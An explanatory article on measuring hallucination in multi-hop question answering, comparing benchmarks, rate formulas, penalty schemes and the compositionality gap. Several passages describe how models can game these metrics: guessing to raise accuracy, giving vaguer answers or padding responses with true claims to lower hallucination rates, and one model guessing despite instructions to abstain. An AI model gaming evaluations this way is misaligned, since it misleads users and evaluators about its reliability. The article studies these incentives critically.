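# Measuring hallucination rates in multi-hop factual question answering

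## What is a hallucination when an answer depends on several facts?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer factual questions, and some of the answers are false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that presents a falsehood as fact. Some of them dislike the word because it likens software to a mind, but it is the usual term in work on measurement. A hallucination rate is roughly how often a model produces hallucinations over a fixed set of questions.

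To answer "In what city was the author of *The Trial* born?", one must first know that Franz Kafka wrote the novel, and then that he was born in Prague. Researchers call this a multi-hop question. Each factual step is a hop, and the single-fact question for each hop is a sub-question, here "Who wrote *The Trial*?" and "In what city was Franz Kafka born?" Kafka is the bridge entity, which *DeFT-RAG* (2026) defines as an intermediate answer that later facts depend on and that the question never names. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) had already used the term, explaining it with a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

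A model can attempt the Kafka question closed-book, using only what it learned in training, or open-book, with documents or a search tool. In either setting it can also abstain by replying with something like "I don't know".

Errors are more likely in longer chains. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the arithmetic. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. At 90% per hop, that limit is 81% for two hops and about 66% for four. Real hops are not independent, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect.

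### The possible outcomes

The Kafka question can come out in at least five ways.

| What the model produces | First hop: the author | Second hop: the birthplace | Usual mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka, born in Prague | Right | Right | Correct |
| Thomas Mann, born in Lübeck | Wrong | Right for Mann | Wrong |
| Kafka, born in Vienna | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "I don't know" | Not given | Not given | Abstention |
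| Max Brod, born in Prague | Wrong | Right for Brod | Correct |

A model could plausibly mistake Brod for the author, because he was Kafka's friend, edited the unfinished manuscript, published it in 1925, and was also born in Prague. A grader who sees only the word "Prague" can't tell that the model attributed the novel to the wrong man. The two wrong answers also don't show which hop failed if the model gives only a city. To find out, researchers have to ask the sub-questions separately or read the model's reasoning.

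A model may also answer "Prague" without identifying the author. If the documents in its prompt mention only one person's birthplace, it can copy that city and skip the first hop. Trivedi and colleagues give an example from an older question set, which asked which satirical novel made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but the accompanying text described only one person as best known for a satirical novel, so a model could answer without identifying him.

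### The standard question sets

Most published rates for multi-hop questions come from a handful of public collections:

- HotpotQA, which Yang and colleagues released in 2018, has 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote, mostly from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 questions, which Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated from templates over Wikipedia and the Wikidata database, each with its chain of facts.
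- MuSiQue, by Trivedi and colleagues, has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, composed from single-fact questions, and a larger version adds unanswerable twins.
- Bamboogle, by Ofir Press and colleagues, has 125 two-hop questions, written by hand and kept because a search engine got them wrong.
- FRAMES, which Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, introduced, has 824 questions that need between two and fifteen Wikipedia articles.

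These sets are old by the standards of the field, but *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), on training search agents, still uses all of them except Bamboogle. In practice, "multi-hop" often means two hops. *ConRAG* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop questions and only 405 four-hop questions among the 2,417 answerable ones in MuSiQue's validation split.

### Hallucination, factual error and other mistakes

A model can get every fact right and still give a wrong answer. Kafka was born on 3 July 1883 and died on 3 June 1924, aged 40. A model that recalls both dates but only subtracts the years will give his age at death as 41, which is an error of arithmetic. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, puts unsupported premises and invalid inferences in separate categories. Another category covers the reuse of an earlier error, as when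 a model mistakes Mann for the author and then looks up Mann's birthplace.

When Krishna and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on the FRAMES benchmark, it got 27% of the questions wrong even with every relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt. About 80% of those errors were on questions that required calculation, table reading or some final processing of the facts. The errors were not necessarily all slips in calculation, but missing knowledge is a poor explanation for most of them.

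By contrast, *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) offers evidence that confident falsehoods come mainly from missing facts. Its experiment used 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions and supplied progressively more of the correct intermediate answers in the prompt. Supplying one fact made confident hallucination worse. With three, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance, and the paper concludes that the model could already reason over the chain. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a three-hop question has only two bridge entities, so a third supplied fact comes close to giving away the answer. The rise after one fact is the more interesting finding, since a model given part of the chain may be more prone to invent the rest than a model given none of it.

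*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, counting only output that conflicts with a source the model had as hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input, such as a document in the prompt, while an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. The paper treats factuality separately, as whether a statement is correct according to an outside authority.

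Factual errors and hallucinations can occur separately. If a model's training text consistently placed Kafka's birth in Vienna, its answer "Vienna" would be a factual error but not a hallucination, because the model reproduced what it learned. If a prompt told the model to answer from a document that mistakenly places the birth in Brno, "Prague" would be true but, by this definition, an intrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues care about the difference because the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when it is unsure can reduce hallucination but doesn't teach it where Kafka was born, whereas a search tool supplies that fact.

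The definition is hard to apply to closed-book answers because the relevant passage could be anywhere in the training data, which outside researchers can seldom inspect. HalluLens assumes that nearly every advanced model has trained on Wikipedia, so its short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, draws 5,000 new questions from there. The test counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or unverifiable, and it scores refusals separately. A second test asks about things that do not exist, such as an animal whose name mixes the names of real species. The training data hardly matters in this test, because any description of the animal must be invented.

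Scoring refusals separately from false answers makes a large difference, because plain accuracy counts both the same way. On PreciseWikiQA, a single-fact test, GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and hallucinated in 45% of the answers it gave. Llama-3.1-405B hallucinated in only 27% of its answers, but it declined 57% of the questions.

Most question-answering tests don't take training data into account. They compare the final answer with a key and count a wrong answer as a hallucination unless the model abstained. Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) follow this usage in *MultiHal*, where they describe factual inconsistencies in model output as "commonly referred to as hallucinations". They also removed every question whose reference answer was a refusal, such as "I have no comment", so their set does not test whether a model declines when it should. Researchers often call wrong answers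 "confident", but they usually mean only that the model gave an answer, and nobody measured its confidence.

Counting every wrong answer as a hallucination is a defensible convention. It needs no access to training data, anyone with the same answer key can repeat it, and a wrong answer such as "Vienna" misleads the reader whatever the training text contained. (Researchers must also choose whether to divide the wrong answers by all questions or only by those answered, which can change the ranking of models.) For multi-hop questions, however, the convention counts some answers that are not hallucinations and misses some that are.

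### Invented facts behind correct answers

Final-answer scoring gives full marks to the Brod answer and to any other chain that contains a false step but reaches the correct answer. *Omanic* (2026) criticizes final-answer scoring in general for this flaw and provides 967 four-hop questions with the answer to every sub-question, so that a grader can check each step.

It is hard to say how often models invent intermediate facts, and the best recent numbers come from tests that are not multi-hop. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examined the written reasoning of six open models on trivia questions and on questions about stories and articles. Between 27% and 55% of the reasoning sentences contained a false fact, depending on the model and the question set. These figures are on the high side because they can include guesses that the model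 later withdraws. In the paper's example, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, withdraws that claim, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as its answer. Two other limitations are that a language model did the fact-checking and that the largest model tested has 30 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial systems. Even so, a test that checks only the final answer would miss all of these false facts whenever that answer is correct.

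Training that rewards only correct final answers, as is common practice, can also overlook false facts in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal trained models this way and then tested them on false facts from the rewarded reasoning. In multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of those falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. Recall rose about as much for retracted claims as for the others.

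Some invented facts are reflected in the final score. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares repeated attempts at the same single-fact question and finds that attempts with a false fact in the reasoning reach the correct answer less often than attempts without one. The gap is modest, though, and many attempts with a false fact still reach the correct answer. False facts should do more harm in multi-hop questions, because the second hop depends directly on the first, but Brod shows that the dependence is not absolute.

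Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) report a more direct measurement for two-hop questions, with the documents supplied, in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*. They took the questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly and asked it the sub-questions one at a time. With everything in English, the model failed the first sub-question alone in 7% of cases. The figure reached 33% for Chinese questions with documents in other languages.

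Those percentages probably don't measure how often the models guessed luckily. Meng and colleagues had already removed the questions that models could answer with one of the documents missing. When they measured how much each document contributed to the correct answer, the one containing the bridge entity accounted for at least a third. So the model seems to have used the information about the bridge entity even where it could not name that entity when asked. A failed sub-question is a reason to suspect that the model reached its answer by a wrong route, but it doesn't show that the model relied on a wrong bridge entity such as Max Brod.

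### Correct answers that count as hallucinations

The opposite error, counting a correct answer as a hallucination, can come from an ambiguous question or an incomplete answer key. Even the running example has a second defensible reading, because Rob Rinder, a British barrister and broadcaster, published a novel called *The Trial* in 2023. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,209 ambiguous questions from MuSiQue and gives two valid answers for each. Its leading example is a question about the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the "Mustang". The Mustang could be Ford's car, which makes the pickup a truck, or Fender's guitar, which makes the pickup a component that senses the strings. A grader whose key lists only the truck would count a correct answer about the guitar pickup as a hallucination.

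It is unclear how many MuSiQue questions are ambiguous. Four language models all classified 9,544 of 24,834 questions as containing a name or word with more than one possible meaning, but only 734 of that type remained in the final set after Park and colleagues had generated answers, filtered and checked. Many of the others may be ambiguous only to a very literal reader. Ambiguity seems common in ordinary use. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Park and colleagues classed 277 of 647 multi-hop queries as ambiguous. Some builders of question sets try to prevent ambiguity. Ho and colleagues, for example, discarded the ambiguous cases they found in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

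Answer keys also go out of date. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five widely used sets against current sources in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the questions whose answers can change over time had an outdated key. Across the eight models they tested, between 8% and 24% of the replies to such questions were up to date but marked wrong. Their automatic lookup was right only about 90% of the time, and the percentages leave out questions with stable answers, so they are a poor guide to the error in a whole test.

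The five sets consist mainly of single-fact questions. Multi-hop questions are more likely to go out of date, because a change in any one of their facts can make the answer key wrong. The Kafka question is safe because a birthplace doesn't change, but the answer to a question about the birthplace of a country's current prime minister can change overnight. FRAMES provides a small but direct measurement of how quickly answers go out of date. When annotators rechecked its questions three months after the initial collection, Krishna and colleagues dropped 5.5% of them because the answer was no longer true. The annotators added a date, such as "As of August 1, 2024", to some of the remaining questions.

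## Which quantity is "the hallucination rate"?

Once a grader has marked every response, researchers still have to decide what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Let C, W and A be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that C + W + A = N, the number of questions asked. Published work uses "hallucination rate" for at least three different fractions.

| Rate | Formula | Decision it informs |
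|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | W/N | How many false answers to plan for if people put these questions to the system |
| Error rate among answers | W/(C + W) | How far to trust an answer the system has given |
| Error rate among non-correct responses | W/(W + A) | Whether the model needs to abstain more often when it doesn't know |

A company that plans to put a chatbot in front of customers needs the wrong-answer share, because it will have to deal with the false answers to all the questions that come in. The error rate among answers, also called selective risk, is more useful to a customer who is already looking at an answer and so knows that the chatbot didn't abstain. The error rate among non-correct responses is mostly useful to developers. It measures how often the model gave a false answer when it could have declined, counting only the questions it didn't get right. It also matters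 in systems that send declined questions to a search engine, because a guess doesn't trigger the search.

A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a hallucination rate of 0% by all three formulas. The rate therefore means little without accuracy (C/N) or coverage, which is why some researchers plot the error rate among answers against coverage.

### How the ranking can reverse

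Suppose two models take the same 100 questions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong-answer share | 15% | 20% |
| Error rate among answers | 15.8% | 33.3% |
| Error rate among non-correct responses | 75% | 33.3% |

Model 1 gives fewer wrong answers, and its answers are more trustworthy. By the last formula, however, its hallucination rate is more than twice Model 2's, because it has only 20 non-correct responses and 15 of them are wrong. (Model 2's last two figures coincide only because it declined exactly as many questions as it got right.)

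The 75% is still informative because it shows that Model 1 seldom declines questions it can't answer correctly, which would matter on harder material. If neither model could answer any of the next 100 questions correctly, and each declined such questions at the same rate as before, Model 1 would give 75 wrong answers and Model 2 would give 33.

But the same rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model 1 learned the answers to four of the five questions it had declined, it would have 84 right, 15 wrong and one abstention. Its error rate among non-correct responses would rise from 75% to 94%, although it gave no more wrong answers. If Model 1 instead forgot the answers to 20 questions it used to get right and declined them, the rate would fall to 37.5%.

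Two identities make it possible to convert one rate into another:

- wrong-answer share = coverage × error rate among answers
- wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × error rate among non-correct responses

On PreciseWikiQA, Bang and colleagues report hallucination rates of 45% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-405B, counting only the questions each model answered. Given how many questions each model declined, these rates imply that GPT-4o answered about 43% of all questions wrongly and Llama about 12%. Of the questions each model did not get right, GPT-4o answered about 92% wrongly instead of declining, and Llama about 17%. Llama has the lower rate by all three measures, but GPT-4o's rate is 1.7 times Llama's by the first and more than five times Llama's by the third. GPT-4o also answered more questions correctly, roughly 53 in 100 against 31.

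The rates differ more on multi-hop questions. If a model gets each hop right 80% of the time, independently, and its failures are split evenly between wrong answers and abstentions, its error rate among non-correct responses is 50% for any number of hops. Its wrong-answer share, however, rises from 10% on single-fact questions to 18% on two-hop questions and about 30% on four-hop questions. Using the first rate, a developer could truthfully report the same hallucination rate on single-fact and four-hop tests, even though users would get false answers about three times as often on four-hop questions.

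### Partly correct answers

Some graders use a fourth mark for answers that are true but not specific enough, such as "Bohemia" for the city where Kafka was born. If P is the number of these partly correct answers, the third formula becomes W/(W + P + A).

Suppose that five of Model 1's 15 wrong answers had been vague but true. It would then have 80 correct answers, 10 wrong, five partly correct and five abstentions, and its rate would be 10/20, or 50%. A grader with no mark for partial answers would have to mark those five as either wrong, for a rate of 75%, or correct, for a rate of 67%. The same responses can therefore produce three different rates, depending on the grading scheme. A model can also lower its rate under the four-mark scheme by giving vaguer answers, such as "Bohemia" when the question asks for a city, which are true but don't fully answer the question.

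### AA-Omniscience

Many of the hallucination rates published with new models use the four-mark version, which comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Its test consists of single-fact questions, so the scores don't measure performance on chains, but the formulas apply equally well to multi-hop tests.

At launch the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer closed-book. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

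A judge model then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is W/(W + P + A), and the headline figure is a net score:

net score = 100 × (C − W)/N

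The net score is accuracy minus the wrong-answer share. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones gets zero. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the wrong-answer share.

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which lets it reason more before answering, was more accurate at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81% and its net score works out to about −10.

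Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The paper puts that rate at 26% and the model's accuracy at 16%. These figures imply that Haiku got about 22% of all questions wrong, more than it got right. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5. Choosing Haiku for its low hallucination rate would therefore not have given more reliable answers than GPT-5, whose rate was three times as high. Haiku's rate was lower because it declined to answer far more often, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that models of this kind may suit systems that can pass a question on to an outside tool.

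### The December 2026 figures

The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Scores on it cannot be compared with those from the launch, partly because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. In the table, "calc." marks figures calculated from the published ones. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Net score | W/(W + P + A) | W/N | W/(C + W) |
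|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 67 | 57% (calc.) | 12% (calc.) | 13% (calc.) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% (calc.) | 48 | 50% | 17% (calc.) | 21% (calc.) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 54 | 11% | 5% (calc.) | 7% (calc.) |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% (calc.) | 46 | 4% | 2% (calc.) | 4% (calc.) |

The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, where it ranks first on both accuracy and net score. Wrong answers made up roughly 51% to 63% of its non-correct responses; the published scores are too rounded to give an exact figure. But it got so many questions right that it answered only about 12% of the whole test wrongly.

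The other rows draw on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon also has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but only at its medium reasoning setting. Its accuracy of 58% and net score of 54 come from the high setting, where the hallucination rate is 11%, so they can't be combined with the 4%. Even without an accuracy for the medium setting, we can bound its errors. Non-correct responses cannot outnumber the questions, so Carbon at medium gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of the test. It may have done this by declining to answer many questions.

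Press coverage tends to report the rate. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, listed Carbon's higher hallucination rate among its trade-offs against Argon, the previous Google model. The rate did rise, from 4% to 11%. But per 100 questions, Carbon got about ten more right than Argon and between two and three more wrong, which many users would accept.

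Reports also mix up the denominators. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described the AA-Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gave Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Those can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. With the right formula, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 40% of all questions and in about 43% of its answers. These figures explain how it could lead the ranking at the time with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy.

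### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report only accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models still make things up. A correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true even of a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

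Their argument starts with pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well. Hallucination isn't inevitable, because a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

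Later training could teach a model to abstain, but according to Kalai and colleagues, developers optimise models for benchmarks that don't reward abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses on a scale and can give partial credit, although its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

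Model 2 from the earlier example illustrates the incentive to guess. Suppose it guessed on the 40 questions it had declined and got four right. Its accuracy would rise from 40% to 44%, moving it up any leaderboard ranked by accuracy, but its share of wrong answers would rise from 20% to 56%. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still improves expected accuracy whenever the search finds nothing useful.

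It is hard to dispute the mathematical point that, under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best response for a test-taker who cares only about the score. It is less certain that this incentive makes real models guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not change the scoring during training and measure the effect. In the launch results of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 often guessed despite an instruction to abstain when unsure. This fits their account, but other causes could produce the same habit. Argon's rate of 4% shows that a developer can produce a model that seldom guesses on such a test while accuracy benchmarks are still common.

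### Choosing a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the instructions. Let *t* be the confidence above which the test should reward an answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

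*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying through by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, which gives the AA-Omniscience net score, and a threshold of zero requires no penalty, which gives plain accuracy.

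On a multi-hop question, the model has to apply the threshold to its confidence in the whole chain. If it is 80% sure of each of two independent hops, it is only 64% sure of the final answer. With a penalty of 3, it should answer either sub-question if it is asked separately, but decline the two-hop question. A model that based its decision only on its confidence in the last hop would answer too often.

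The size of the penalty can decide which model wins. The table recalculates three of the AA-Omniscience results with larger penalties.

| Model and reasoning setting | Penalty 1 (published) | Penalty 3 (calc.) | Penalty 9 (calc.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead at a penalty of 1, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. At a penalty of 3, the differences in score are smaller than the rounding error in the inputs. At a penalty of 9, the ranking is the reverse of the published one, regardless of how the published figures were rounded.

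### Objections to penalties

An obvious objection to that table is that the choice of penalty determines which model wins. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does, and that this harm varies too much between uses for one test to capture. They propose telling the model the threshold. A model that knows the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, so the same model could in principle be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, some models will happen to suit it and others won't. The recalculated scores above are therefore unfair to Fable 5.2, which was given only a general instruction to abstain when unsure. It might have declined many more questions if it had known that a mistake would lose nine points. The instruction is imprecise even for the published score. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty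 is 1, but it could reasonably read "better to abstain than be wrong" as advice to decline.

Penalizing wrong answers can also give a high rank to a model that answers nothing. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. They reply that real models don't behave like this, since the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions and the next 65%. The reply works for the net score, because a model scores at best zero by declining and the leading models are now far above that. It is weaker for the hallucination rate. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, although it is a very small model that is unlikely to have known many of the answers.

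Another difficulty is that a penalty helps only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that existing models may not be able to do this. They suggest checking by running a test at several announced thresholds and seeing whether accuracy and error rate change as they should. A model that answers the same questions whether the penalty is 1 or 9 is ignoring the instruction or has no usable estimate of its confidence.

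The three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude. A birthday that is off by one day is penalized as much as one that is off by six months, and a cautious reply such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" and defend it as an improvement on two categories. This seems right for short factual answers, where a mark for partial answers covers most of the remaining cases.

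They worry more that new hallucination tests will change little if the tests developers care about most still reward guessing. They would rather add penalties to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software. Artificial Analysis partly does this in its Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests that gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Under those weights, Fable 5.2 and Carbon at its high setting would each earn about 10 of the 15 available points, even though their net scores differ by 13. A model that declined every question would earn 5. So the index does reward abstention, but it weighs knowledge against caution quite differently from the net score on the same test.

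### Counting claims instead of answers

All the rates so far treat a response as a single unit. That suits a question whose answer is one city, but a biography or a legal memo can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Kalai and colleagues note that a long response could count as an error if it contains any falsehood, but that it would be more natural to consider how many it contains. To turn that count into a rate, a grader splits the response into separate factual claims, checks each one and divides the number of false claims by the total.

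The hallucination rate per claim can be very different from the rate per response. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, 64% of responses with 20 claims will contain at least one falsehood. A developer could correctly describe that system as 95% accurate or as wrong most of the time. Atmakuru and Goyal reported the share of reasoning sentences that were false, which is closer to a rate per claim and is not comparable with the share of answers that were wrong.

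Which approach is better depends on how people use the response. Someone who skims a biography for background may care about how much of it is true. A lawyer who files a memo with one invented precedent is in trouble even if the rest is good. Artificial Analysis, in its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

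A model can lower its rate per claim by padding its answers. The answer "Kafka, born in Vienna" makes two claims, that Kafka wrote *The Trial* and that he was born in Vienna. The second is false, so the rate is 50%. If the model adds that Kafka wrote in German, worked for an insurance company and died in 1924, the rate drops to 20%, but the answer is still wrong. Abstentions also drop out of the calculation, because they contain no claims about the subject. A rate per claim therefore needs a measure of coverage beside it, as the error rate among answers does.

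The hallucination rate also depends on how responses are averaged. Suppose one response has 20 claims and another has two, and each contains one falsehood. Pooling the claims gives 2 false out of 22, or 9%. Averaging the two responses' rates, 5% and 50%, gives 27.5%. Pooling gives more weight to longer responses, so a model that is verbose on familiar subjects and brief on obscure ones will look better by that method.

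For multi-hop questions, counting false claims catches errors that scoring only the final answer misses. Suppose the correct answer is "Kafka, born in Prague." The answer "Max Brod, born in Prague" has the right city but the wrong person, so one of its two claims is false. "Thomas Mann, born in Lübeck" and "Kafka, born in Vienna" also have one false claim each. All three answers therefore have the same per-claim rate, although only the first ends in the right city and the other two go wrong at different hops.

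## At which step does a chain of facts go wrong?

Suppose a model answers "Vienna" when asked where the author of *The Trial* was born. It may lack a fact, either who wrote the novel or where Kafka was born, or it may have both facts and fail to combine them. A search tool can supply a missing fact, but it won't necessarily help a model that fails to combine facts it already has.

### What single-hop accuracy predicts

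The simplest check is to ask the sub-questions separately and multiply the accuracies. By the same arithmetic Trivedi and colleagues use, 90% accuracy per hop gives 81% for two hops and about 66% for four. This baseline assumes that failures at different hops are independent and that the model always combines the facts it knows.

The independence assumption is usually wrong. A model that can name the author of a famous novel can probably also name the author's birthplace, but it may be unable to name either for an obscure novel. If the model lacks both facts for the same 10% of questions, it can score 90%. If the gaps never overlap, it lacks one fact for 20% of questions and can score only 80%. Missing facts alone could therefore produce any two-hop score between 80% and 90%, or any four-hop score between 60% and 90%.

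A two-hop score of 70% would be too low for missing facts alone to explain, so the model must be failing to combine some of the facts it has. If it scored 95%, it would be answering more questions correctly than its knowledge of the facts could explain, so some of the right answers must come from luck, as with Max Brod, or from a shortcut. One such shortcut is possible when the first and last items in the chain appeared together in the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude it in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Between 80% and 90%, the averages can't separate these causes, and researchers have to compare the results question by question.

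### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues, who also wrote Bamboogle, did this in 2022. They looked at the two-hop questions for which a model had answered both sub-questions correctly, and measured how often it still got the full question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap. If a model knows both facts for 80 of 100 questions and answers 60 of those 80 correctly, its gap is 20/80, or 25%. (Dividing by all 100 questions would give 20%, so readers need to check the denominator here too.)

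Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models of the time on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed on some questions even when they could give both facts correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), asking for bare answers such as the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne, 1971). The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

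Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini's was 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These figures pool four tasks of 100 questions each, but only two of the tasks are factual. The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym and for the double of a number plus 100, so the figures are only a rough guide to the gap on factual questions.

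*ImplicitHop* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement because its chains use only facts that the models know, so the baseline is 100% at any length. With reasoning switched off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions correctly, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. On chains of four or more hops, none got more than 12% right. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, the same models got at least 94% right on chains of up to three hops. This suggests that they could follow a short chain but couldn't reliably use a name they had not written down to recall the next fact.

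Research on the inner workings of models offers a partial explanation. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the early layers often identify the bridge entity correctly but the later ones fail to use it. Writing down "Franz Kafka" avoids this problem because the model can then process the name from the first layer again.

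Models are getting better at combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (radon, number 86). GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on the four-hop questions. These accuracies aren't adjusted for whether the model knew each fact, so some of the failures may reflect missing facts. The Gemini figures are less certain because the model has no setting to disable reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly.

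Gemini's two-hop accuracy was 60% when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, but 46% without the count. A test meant to measure what a model can do "without reasoning" can therefore give quite different results depending on how much filler text follows the question.

Experiments with invented facts rule out shortcuts, because the model can't have seen the answer before. They mostly give bleaker results:

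- *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used a set of 100,000 people and asked questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" Even where the models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, they seldom answered the combined question correctly in most of the settings tested.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models with up to 8 billion parameters gave birth years almost perfectly when asked directly. When the year had to come through a second person born in the same year, only the largest reached about 50%, and most of the others were close to guessing.
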